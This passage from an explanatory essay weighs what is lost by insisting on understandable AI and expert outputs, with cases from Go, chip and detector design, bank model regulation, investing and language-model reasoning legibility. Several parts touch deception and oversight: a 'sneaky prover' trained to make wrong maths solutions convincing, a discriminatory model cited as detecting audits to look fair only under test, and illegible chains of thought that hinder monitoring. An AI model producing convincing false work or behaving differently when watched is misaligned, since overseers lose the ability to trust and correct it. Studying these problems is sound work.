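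During the test, the players had little time, couldn't ask AlphaZero what was wrong with their own ideas, and got no credit if they noted the right move but then rejected it. They might have learned more with better teaching. But they were also among the strongest players in the world, and an ordinary club player would probably have learned less. The number of AlphaZero's moves that pass a comprehension requirement therefore depends a lot on whether a world champion or an amateur has to understand them.

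### What Go players learned

Professional Go players are a better test than a few puzzles because they have had years to learn from AI. In comments that DeepMind (2017) published, Zhou Ruiyang said AlphaGo had made players feel that "no move is impossible to play anymore".

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues measured the change using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if the player had made KataGo's top-rated move.

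The quality of human Go players' moves had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to try new moves more often, and these were better than new moves had been in the past. This suggests that AI did more than give them a few moves to copy.

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang and colleagues found a similar improvement in about 750,000 moves. Players made fewer mistakes, and their worst mistakes became smaller. The improvement was largest early in the game and among younger players.

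Both studies use a program to judge the players, so someone who copies a similar program will get a high score. Players improved most at the start of the game, where copying is easiest because the same positions keep coming up. Some of their progress is therefore probably memorization. A move wouldn't pass a comprehension requirement if the player knows that the program recommends it but can't say why.

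Still, when an opponent leaves the memorized moves, professionals can respond well only if they have understood something about them. Free programs such as Leela Zero, which appeared in 2017, made that understanding easier to gain. Instead of guessing why AlphaGo had played a move, players could try an alternative and see how the program would punish it.

This is good evidence that people can come to understand more moves after AI has overtaken them. It doesn't show that the gap between people and programs has narrowed, because the programs have improved too. The best professionals still lose to top programs unless they start with a few extra stones on the board.

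### Chips that look random

Engineers face a similar problem when a program designs something they have to build. In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, described a way to use AI to design parts of wireless chips. These parts are tiny pieces of metal that guide high-frequency signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape, such as a ring or a straight line, and adjust its size.

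The researchers divided the available area into small squares, each of which could be metal or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares has about 10¹²⁰ possible patterns, so nobody can test them all. A neural network learned to predict how a pattern would behave, which is much faster than a full physical simulation. Another program used these predictions to search for a pattern with the properties the engineers wanted.

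The search took minutes, while engineers can spend weeks on such a design. The results look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that people "cannot really understand them" but that they can work better than conventional designs. The team built chips with some of these structures and measured their performance. The improvement can't be given as a single figure, because the chips do different jobs and part of the benefit is the time saved.

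An engineering team that only accepted shapes it could explain would have to do without these designs. But engineers can simulate a chip, make one and test it at every frequency that matters before they sell it. They also know the laws that govern the signals, though they lack a short explanation of why a particular pattern works better than others. Sengupta has said that the AI also produces faulty designs, which people have to correct. So the engineers rely on checking designs they can't fully explain, which seems reasonable for a small part with a precise job.

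An older experiment shows how testing can miss problems that an engineer who understood the design would expect. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let a program evolve a circuit directly on a chip, keeping the versions that were best at telling a low tone from a high one. The final circuit did this almost perfectly with very few components. Some of them weren't connected to the rest in any normal way, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It had come to depend on physical quirks of that piece of silicon, so it did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it was sensitive to temperature. Testing the circuit only in its original position and at room temperature would have missed both problems.

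### Detectors for gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by sending laser light down two tunnels, each four kilometers long, and measuring very small differences between the returning beams.

In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to look for better detector designs. It started with large grids of mirrors, lasers and other parts, and adjusted their properties to make a simulated detector more sensitive. For certain kinds of events, the best designs could observe up to 50 times the volume of the universe that the best design by human experts could. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, 50 times the volume means seeing about 3.7 times as far.

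Adhikari, a physicist at Caltech who has worked on LIGO for decades, told Anil Ananthaswamy of *Quanta Magazine* that the program's early designs were a mess, with no sense of symmetry or beauty. He said he would have called such a design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

The researchers simplified the designs and spent months trying to understand them. In one, the program had added a three-kilometer ring in which light circulates before reaching the sensor. They realized that the ring reduces noise from quantum effects. Russian physicists had worked out the principle decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its designers had thought of it. If that meant it could detect events 10 to 15% farther away, LIGO would have detected roughly a third to a half more of them.

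People rejected or doubted the design at first and understood it later, as they did with move 37 and several of the mathematical proofs from 2026. A physicist who threw it away because it looked absurd would have lost a real improvement, while studying it took only a few months, a short time for an observatory that takes decades to plan and build.

These gains exist only in simulations so far, because nobody has built one of the detectors. A program that searches for the highest simulated sensitivity may find a design that scores well only because of an error in the simulation. Unlike a chip, a full-size detector is far too expensive to build just to test the design. If physicists understand how a design works, they can check whether a feature such as a noise-reducing ring should work in a real tunnel with real mirrors. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari have published 50 of the program's designs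 for others to study, but they haven't explained them all. It's hard to know whether rejecting the unexplained designs would mean giving up a more sensitive detector or avoiding spending a lot of money on one that doesn't work.

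## What banks and investors pay for models they can explain

Banks may wait years to find out whether a loan was a good idea, unlike engineers, who can test a chip before they sell it. Regulators have therefore long wanted banks to understand the models they use. There are also detailed records of who repaid and which shares rose, so researchers can estimate what people lose by insisting on a model or strategy they can explain.

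### What US regulators expect of banks

For 15 years the main US text on the subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Neither document bans models that people can't understand.

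Under SR 11-7, a bank's reviewers should assess a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning the quality of its design. The theory behind the model should generally agree with published research and sound industry practice. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter introducing the guidance to local banks, documentation should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it works.

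A strict reader could take the guidance to require that people understand the models. But it is unclear whether it's enough for a reviewer to know what data a model learned from, how it combines thousands of small decision trees and where it tends to fail, if they still can't follow how it turned one applicant's data into a score.

Banks should also subject their models to "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people look for a model's limitations and get it changed where necessary. These people need a reason to find faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to make managers act. They can test even a black box by trying extreme inputs, comparing its forecasts with what happened, or comparing it with another model.

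SR 26-2 keeps the requirement for effective challenge but loosens the one for conceptual soundness. The regulators now accept that examining the theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. In 2011, benchmarking, which means comparing a model with an alternative, was mainly a way to monitor models already in use. A bank can now use it as evidence that a design is sound, which moves the standard some way from understanding a model towards evaluating it. One risk is that two black-box models trained on data from the same boom years may make similar predictions about a recession and both be wrong.

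Both documents treat complexity as a source of risk, so a bank that uses a complex model for important decisions should test and review it more thoroughly. The extra work costs money but doesn't rule the model out.

SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change, withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring, and promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI.

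In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), but this framework isn't enforceable either. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well. The OCC suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. For example, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it rates a system's risk, along with whether the system's decisions are reversible and how they affect customers.

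Banks may avoid opaque models even without a ban, because they don't know how an examiner will react. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* describes dealers' worries that an earlier request for information would lead to rules that stifle new methods. In American Banker, the opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that SR 11-7 addressed the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognizes the risk of not using models. Another opinion piece there, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must resolve many questions about AI themselves. If banks respond by sticking to familiar models, they may lose accuracy even though no regulator asked them to avoid newer ones.

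### Telling people why they can't have a loan

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision or tell them they can ask for those reasons. It isn't enough to say that an applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can find the reasons for rejecting an applicant. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and report the factors with the biggest shortfalls. If an applicant gets 10 points for payment history and 25 for length of credit history, while people who only just qualified average 40 and 30, the lender would list payment history first.

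A black-box model doesn't assign points to each factor, but lenders can estimate how much each one contributed to a prediction. A popular method called SHAP does this by averaging how much the prediction changes when the model takes a factor into account. This is a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's warning applies, and the lender may give a reason that doesn't reflect how the model works.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders they can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in 2023 that they can't just tick the closest item on a standard form if the real reason is something else. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not from the guidance.

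This duty is much weaker than a comprehension requirement. A lender has to tell applicants which facts actually counted against them, such as the age of a car, even if they can't see what those facts have to do with repaying a loan. But nobody has to know why those facts predict default.

The EU's AI Act treats most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. These systems have to be transparent enough for lenders to interpret their output, and people can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

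In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, where a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A useful explanation might show how different data would have changed the result. A lender can produce this kind of explanation for a black-box model by changing one input at a time.

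In July 2025, the European Central Bank revised its guide to the models that banks use to calculate their capital. It expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable, and it allows more complex models if banks can show that the better performance justifies the complexity.

### When a regulator should allow complex models

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, asked whether a regulator should insist on models simple enough to understand completely. Their alternative is to let the lender use any model and to audit a short summary of it. The audit works like this:

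1. The lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay. Call its ideal model L.
2. The regulator would prefer a different model, R, perhaps because it cares more about recessions or about equal treatment of ethnic groups.
3. The regulator can't take in a whole complex model. It sees only a summary, which is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few facts about the borrowers.
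4. The regulator decides what the numbers in this summary must be.
5. The lender chooses the most accurate model that produces those numbers.

Blattner and colleagues show that the lender will follow the regulator's wishes in the part of the model that the summary captures and follow its own in the rest. An audit is therefore imperfect whenever the lender and the regulator disagree about something outside the summary.

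A fully transparent model has the opposite problem. The regulator controls all of it, but the model may be too simple to predict well. The audit gives the regulator a better result than the simple model if:

the part of (L − R) that the audit misses < the part of R that the simple model can't express

Each side is an average squared error. Simple models are therefore inefficient for the regulator when the best model is complicated and the regulator's disagreement with the lender is small or easy to summarize.

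One of their examples involves two facts about a borrower, a past default and a home-equity line of credit, which is a loan facility secured on the borrower's house. Suppose half of borrowers have defaulted before, 30% have a home-equity line, and the two facts are unrelated. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default lowers the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. The lender finds that a home-equity line raises it by 5 points on average. The regulator, who is thinking about a recession, wants the model to lower it by 10 points. With these made-up numbers, the results are:

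| Rule | Average squared distance from the regulator's ideal model |
|---|---|
| Simple model that uses only past defaults | 21 |
| Any model, with an audit of past defaults | 47 |
| Any model, with an audit of home-equity lines | 0 |

The first audit is useless because it checks something that the lender and the regulator already agree on. The simple model does better because it ignores home-equity lines. But the second audit checks what the lender and the regulator disagree on, so the regulator gets exactly the model it wants, including the useful information about past defaults.

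Like the first audit, many explanation tools pick the facts that best summarize a model's overall behavior, which may not be the facts the regulator is worried about. Blattner and colleagues prove that in their theoretical model, the best audit uses the facts that best predict where the two sides disagree. If the regulator is worried about unequal treatment of ethnic groups, these are the facts that best predict a borrower's ethnic group.

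A simple model can create a conflict between a software company and a hospital, even if they agree on each patient's risk. Suppose they care about different groups of patients. An unrestricted model can be accurate for both groups. But a model that has to leave out an important fact can't be accurate for every patient, and the company and the hospital will disagree about which patients it should fit best.

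### What five variables cost a lender

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model combined many decision trees and used 518 variables from credit reports to predict who would repay over the next two years. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and the audits also covered five variables.

In the first test, the regulator wanted to reduce the gap between the scores of ethnic minorities and everyone else. The researchers assumed that the lender would approve anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%:

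| Model | Minorities' disadvantage in approval rates, percentage points | Average squared error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 | 28% |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 | 21% |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 | 15% |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 | 12% |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the errors, of the share of the differences in repayment that each model can predict. The simple models lose about half of the complex model's predictive power. With a targeted audit, the lender loses only about a quarter, and the gap in approval rates almost disappears.

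This is strong evidence against limiting lenders to five variables, but weaker evidence against interpretable models. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, not much worse than the complex model's 0.0934. So about 15% of the simple model's extra error comes from its linear form, and 85% comes from leaving out 513 variables. A model that used only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, which is also lower than that of either five-variable model.

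A linear model with 518 variables isn't necessarily easy to understand, though. In one of the researchers' regressions, two variables that record nearly the same missing information have weights of about +9.5 and −9.5. These large weights almost cancel out, so someone who read only one would badly misunderstand the model. Nobody tested a model between these extremes, such as an explainable boosting machine with 30 variables, which might have kept most of the accuracy.

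In the second test, which was about recessions, the complex model approved 53% of the applicants who would default in normal times and 90% of those who would repay. The lender's simple model approved 63% and 88%. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 applicants would default, that each default costs the lender $2,000, and that each good customer earns it $500. The lender would then make about $221,000 with the complex model and $186,000, or 16% less, with the simple one. These amounts are made up, but they show how a modest difference in accuracy can eliminate a sizable share of a lender's profit.

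Here the targeted audit made the lender's predictions more pessimistic. In normal times the audited model still made better approval decisions than the simple model, approving 56% of defaulters and 89% of good customers, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate. If the lender cares about those probabilities, as the researchers assume, it would prefer a simple model of its own choosing to an audited complex one. So the two sides may not always both prefer the audit.

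The audits also depend on the regulator knowing what to look for, since regulators, like the refrigerator buyers in Wentworth's example, can't check for faults they haven't thought of. A lender might also fool the audit. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a discriminatory model can be built to detect when a popular explanation tool is testing it and to give fair results only during the test.

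### Other estimates from lending

A contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO in 2018 supports Rudin's view. Entrants had to predict who would repay a home-equity line of credit, using 23 variables about each of roughly 10,000 borrowers, and explain their predictions. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues sorted the variables into ten groups, such as payment problems, scored each group separately, and combined the ten scores into one. Their model was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried. A loan officer could see which group had lowered someone's score and which variables in that group were responsible.

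Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó of the Bank of Spain found a larger cost in *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default* (2021). They used data from a big Spanish bank to calculate how much capital it would have to hold against losses. A model that combined many decision trees would have reduced this by 12.4% to 17% compared with a simpler regression, freeing up that capital for other uses. The freed capital isn't profit, and regulators might not let a bank keep the saving if they trusted the more complex model less. The most complex models weren't always the most accurate.

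These results are similar to those on other tables of data, where interpretable models often perform nearly as well as black boxes and sometimes clearly worse. In lending, a small difference matters more because a bank applies the same model to millions of people.

### Strategies that investors can't follow

A company's shareholders are in a similar position to the owner of an AI, because they have to judge plans made by managers who know much more than they do. If shareholders value only the plans they can follow, managers have a reason to avoid the others.

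In 1999 analysts at the brokerage PaineWebber wrote that assessing Monsanto took expertise in drugs, farm chemicals and biotechnology, which Wall Street usually analyzed separately. They thought Monsanto would probably have to change its structure to be valued fairly. Monsanto merged with a drug company the next year, and its farming business was fully independent again by 2002, though the separation had other causes too.

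Lubomir Litov, Patrick Moreton and Todd Zenger start from this case in *Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox* (2012). They studied US companies from 1985 to 2007 and measured how much each company's mix of businesses differed from the usual mix in its main industry. Companies with more unusual strategies attracted less attention from analysts, which lowered their stock market value. Apart from this effect, companies with more unusual strategies tended to be worth more. So managers face a dilemma, because the strategies that can earn the most are also the ones investors find hardest to assess.

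This is a correlation, and an odd mix of businesses is only a rough sign that a strategy is hard to understand. Some of these companies may have had a brilliant plan, and others may just have bought businesses that didn't belong together. Investors who value both kinds cautiously aren't necessarily making a mistake.

In *Analyst Specialization and Conglomerate Stock Breakups* (2001), Stuart Gilson and colleagues studied 103 cases from 1990 to 1995 in which a company split off a business or gave it separate shares. More specialists then covered the businesses, and analysts' forecasts became 30% to 50% more accurate. But a business can become easier to forecast without becoming more profitable, and if the parts worked better together, separating them lowered the owners' profits.

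Managers might knowingly choose a worse plan because investors understand it. Suppose the furniture company has an ordinary plan worth €8 million, which investors understand, and an unusual one worth €12 million. Of the similar unusual plans investors have seen, half were worth €12 million and half only €2 million. They can't tell which kind this is, so they value it at €7 million. If the managers' bonuses depend only on this year's share price, they will choose the ordinary plan, and the shareholders will lose €4 million.

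Managers usually care about the long run as well. Let w be the weight they give to the current share price. The unusual plan is then worth this much to them, in millions of euros:

7w + 12(1 − w)

This is less than 8 if w is more than 0.8, so most managers would still choose the better plan. But if investors come to believe that only managers with bad plans choose unusual ones, they will value the plan at €2 million, and managers will reject it if w is more than 0.4. The investors' belief can therefore become true, because it leads managers with good plans to stop choosing unusual ones.

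*The Lemons Problem in Markets for Strategy* (Benner and Zenger, 2016) describes this problem. The name comes from the market for used cars, where buyers can't tell which cars are good and won't pay enough for them, so the owners of good cars don't sell. Managers can try to avoid this problem by keeping their company private, finding a few patient investors who will study their plan, or explaining it better. An AI that can explain its plans well would help its owners in the same way.

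### Do investments with a theory behind them do better?

Investors also have to decide whether to trust a pattern that they can't explain. Researchers have found hundreds of predictors of which shares will do better than others, such as how fast a company is growing. Some come with a theory about why they should work. Others come from data mining, which means testing a huge number of patterns and keeping the ones that worked in the past.

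There's a good argument for demanding a theory. If only 1% of possible patterns are real, and a test detects 80% of the real ones while 5% of the others pass by luck, a pattern that passes has only a 14% chance of being real. If a good theory narrows the search to patterns of which 20% are real, a pattern that passes the same test has an 80% chance.

David Leinweber made the same point with a joke in *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*. He found that butter production in Bangladesh "explained" 75% of the movements of the US stock market over ten years. Adding US cheese production and the number of sheep in both countries raised the figure to 99%.

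But a stricter test can partly make up for the lack of a theory. Under the standard that Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu recommended in 2016, only 0.27% of false patterns pass, and a pattern that passes has about a 60% chance of being real even with no theory behind it. The stricter test also misses more real patterns, detecting only about 42% of them.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, first released in 2022, Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann tested whether theories help in practice. They compared about 200 published predictors with patterns mined from 29,000 accounting ratios. Each ratio was a simple formula, such as the change in one item in a company's accounts divided by another item. They kept the ratios that passed an ordinary statistical test. About 1,300 of the 29,000 would pass by luck even if none could predict returns.

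The published predictors and the mined ones both kept roughly half of their original returns after the period in which researchers had found them. Predictors with a theory based on risk or on a formal economic model did no better than the rest. If anything, the published predictors that did best came from researchers who didn't commit to any explanation.

An earlier version of the paper sorted the published predictors by the explanations researchers had given for them. Researchers attributed 18% to risk, meaning that investors earn more on these shares because they take more risk, and 59% to mistakes by other investors. The explanation was unclear for the other 23%. After publication, returns from the predictors with a risk-based theory fell by 65%, compared with 50% for the others. If investors were being paid for taking a risk, the returns should have lasted longer.

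Understanding may still be useful to investors despite these results. Researchers can usually think of a story to explain a pattern they have already found, but such a story is much weaker evidence than a theory that predicted the pattern in advance. The study tested the theories that economists published, not the best theories possible. The accounting ratios also lack a rationale but are interpretable models, since anyone can calculate them by hand, so the study doesn't show how investors would do with complicated black boxes.

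Still, a fund that used only predictors with a published theory would have missed many others that worked just as well, and its managers might have overestimated how safe it was.

### Funds that trade on signals they can't explain

Renaissance Technologies, a US hedge fund company, is the best-known example of investors who don't insist on an explanation. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that by 1997, more than half of the new trading signals its researchers found were ones they couldn't fully understand. They used those signals anyway if the statistical evidence was strong enough. The company's main fund, Medallion, earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018.

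Robert Mercer, one of Renaissance's leaders, told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that some signals the firm had traded on for 15 years made no sense, and that if they had, someone else would have found them. This supports the handicap view. When a pattern has an obvious explanation, many investors look for it, and their trading makes it less profitable. The patterns that stay profitable may therefore be the ones few people would think of. A good warehouse plan doesn't usually lose its value when competitors understand it, so a comprehension requirement may be an unusually large handicap in financial markets.

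Nobody outside Renaissance knows how much of its profit came from signals it couldn't explain. It also had excellent data, low trading costs and a lot of borrowed money. It didn't accept every signal, either. According to Zuckerman, its researchers would have ignored a finding that shares did better if their ticker symbols began with the letter A.

Man Group, a large British investment company, built a machine learning system that made money in tests, but its engineers couldn't explain the system's trades. For years the company didn't let it manage clients' money. In 2014 Man began to use it, first on a small scale. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that by 2015, AI was responsible for about half of the profits in one of Man's biggest funds, although it controlled only a small part of the fund's assets. This suggests that the company's earlier caution had been expensive, but one good year is weak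 evidence about an investment strategy, and few companies tell reporters about unexplainable systems that lost money.

When a trading strategy starts to lose money, owners who don't understand it can't easily tell whether they have been unlucky or the pattern it relied on has disappeared. In August 2007, many funds that traded with computer models suddenly lost a lot of money at the same time. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed these events by simulating a simple strategy that bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had done well. It lost 6.9% in three days, then gained 5.9% on the fourth, so a fund that abandoned the strategy on the third day would have missed the recovery.

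Khandani and Lo think that one or more big funds had to sell quickly, which hurt everyone who held similar shares. A manager who knew why a strategy worked could have asked whether that reason still applied, and might have decided to wait. But the simulated strategy was easy to understand and still lost money. A manager who understood it wouldn't have known how many other funds were doing the same thing, or when they would stop selling.

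A fund's clients may also leave if nobody can explain a loss to them. Their withdrawals can force the fund to sell at a bad time even if its strategy is sound, so an explanation can be worth money even to a fund that doesn't need one to find good trades.

Renaissance dealt with some of these risks by often putting less money at first into signals it didn't understand, while its researchers looked for a reason they worked. In many cases they found one later, after the fund had already profited from trades that more cautious competitors had rejected. This works well for trades because a fund can make thousands of small ones and quickly find out how they did. It would be much harder for the furniture company, which can't test a move by relocating 1% of its warehouse.

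## What readable reasoning costs language models

Trading signals don't come with reasons, but a language model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers. Its owner could read that text to understand the model's plan. This works only if the text is clear and gives good reasons for the plan, and training a model to write such text may make it less accurate. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy in several ways, mostly on school mathematics and puzzles with known answers.

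### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can do only a limited amount of computation before each one. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a model's reasoning to the working someone jots down during a hard maths problem. The model writes down intermediate results in text called a chain of thought, reads them back as input and continues from there.

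Suppose a problem takes 1,000 calculations, each depending on the result of the one before, and a model can do 100 of them before writing each token. The model has to write down at least nine intermediate results before it can finish.

A chain of thought helps a language model even if no person can read it. Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. A clear chain of thought gets the same reward as a muddled one that leads to the same answer, so the text can gradually become hard for people to follow.

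The Chinese company DeepSeek put no constraints on how its model R1-Zero reasoned, because the developers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's score on AIME, a US mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

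An owner who asks for "readable reasoning" might want any of these:

- A readable solution is a finished explanation that lets someone check the answer, like a memo to the furniture company's directors.
- A readable trace is a chain of thought that people can follow, like clear working notes.
- A faithful trace is a chain of thought that reflects how the model really arrived at its answer.

A model can write a clear solution after hard-to-follow reasoning, and it can also write out readable reasoning that has no effect on its answer. If people only need to understand the plan, a sound, readable solution is enough. An owner who distrusts the AI's motives also needs an accurate record of the reasoning that produced it.

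### The legibility tax

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions must also be easy to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

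The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People were good at this before the model's training, but became slower and less accurate as it went on. They did worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check would have been most useful.

The researchers then trained models to play a game with three roles. Suppose the problem is to find the price of three €40 shelves with 10% off:

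1. The helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. It might write that the shelves cost €120, the discount is €12 and the price is €108.
2. The sneaky prover tries to convince the verifier of a wrong solution. It might take 10% off only one shelf and arrive at €116.
3. The verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

One model served as both provers, with different instructions for each. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the provers to write solutions that the verifier would accept.

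In a perfect version of this game, the helpful prover would always write a correct solution and the verifier would always accept it (completeness). The verifier would also reject every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it (soundness). Real models can only approximate this, but the verifiers did become harder to fool.

The model trained only for correct answers got about 80% of the problems right, and the more readable model, called the helpful prover, got about 60%. This 20-percentage-point difference is the legibility tax, and the helpful prover made about twice as many mistakes.

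People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. People also seemed to miss more of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from how the researchers set the rewards. The version that worked best gave a fixed penalty to any solution that the verifier scored as less convincing than average, even if it was correct. The helpful prover could therefore lose less by writing a wrong solution that scored well than a correct one that scored below average. The researchers also tried putting correctness first, but then the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

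The gap in ability between the prover and the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as big as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Better settings might have fixed both problems, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the work. If so, training against a weak verifier could become less useful as AI gets further ahead of people.

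Every grade-school problem has a correct solution that people can understand, so the best understandable solution is as good as the best solution of any kind. By the definition at the start, the cost of a comprehension requirement is zero here. The tax instead reflects how hard it was to train one model to be both correct and convincing, and a better training method might recover the missing 20 points.

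### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the work between two models. They first trained a solver to get correct answers, regardless of how readable its solutions were. They then trained a translator to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the solver's answer. They also used a "sneaky" translator to make wrong answers convincing, so that the verifier would learn to catch them.

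They tested the models on 1,024 problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy differed by about one problem. So the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by making reasoning readable, almost disappeared. Similarly, a robot can avoid a detour by explaining its best route.

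This is a small experiment. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a weak model by today's standards, and the problems were again grade-school maths. Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and better organized, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They also call the translator "faithful", meaning only that its final answer matches the solver's, so it could still invent a completely different argument for that answer.

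Kim and Lee suggest that the single model also did so badly because it had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, without first writing a chain of thought. Today's reasoning models usually write their working first and then a separate answer for the reader, so they may already avoid much of the loss in performance that Kirchner and colleagues measured.

### Keeping the working notes readable

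Developers may also want people to be able to follow the chain of thought itself. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained R1 with an extra reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the chosen language / all words in the chain of thought

The developers tested the effect of a reward for keeping to one language by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, both with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward but kept to one language with it. The reward left its maths performance about the same and made its coding slightly worse. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a "slight degradation", which the developers accepted because people prefer the more readable text. But a chain of thought written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow, so this test may capture only part of the performance lost by making reasoning readable.

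The loss can be much larger when the model doesn't reason well in the reader's language. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) trained models on 100 to 250 examples of reasoning in the user's language. The models then used that language much more often, but their accuracy fell markedly. In *Think Natively* (2025), a small model became more accurate without the reward for using the right language, but it answered every question in English.

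*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes earlier findings that the loss is greatest for languages with less training data. Newer training methods seem to reduce this loss for widely used languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) mentions a 2026 project that moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the model's weakness in some languages, not from readability itself. A reader who knows only Japanese could let the model reason in English and have another program translate it.

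Some models write reasoning that isn't clear in any language. Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that all except the Claude models often wrote partly illegible reasoning followed by a clear answer. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts, its accuracy fell by 53%.

The strange passages seem to be useful to the model, but they may not need to be illegible. Deleting half of an engineer's notes would also cause mistakes, even if the engineer could have written them clearly. Jose also compared different chains of thought for the same question and found no link between their legibility and whether the answer was right. If illegible reasoning had a big advantage, the less legible chains should have been right more often.

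Owners can also make a model's reasoning more readable by using more computing power. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer chains of thought usually reveal more about what a model is doing. An owner could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller, about equally capable one that reasons at length. Each answer would take more computing and so cost more money, but the owner wouldn't have to give up any good plans.

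### When the written reasons have no effect

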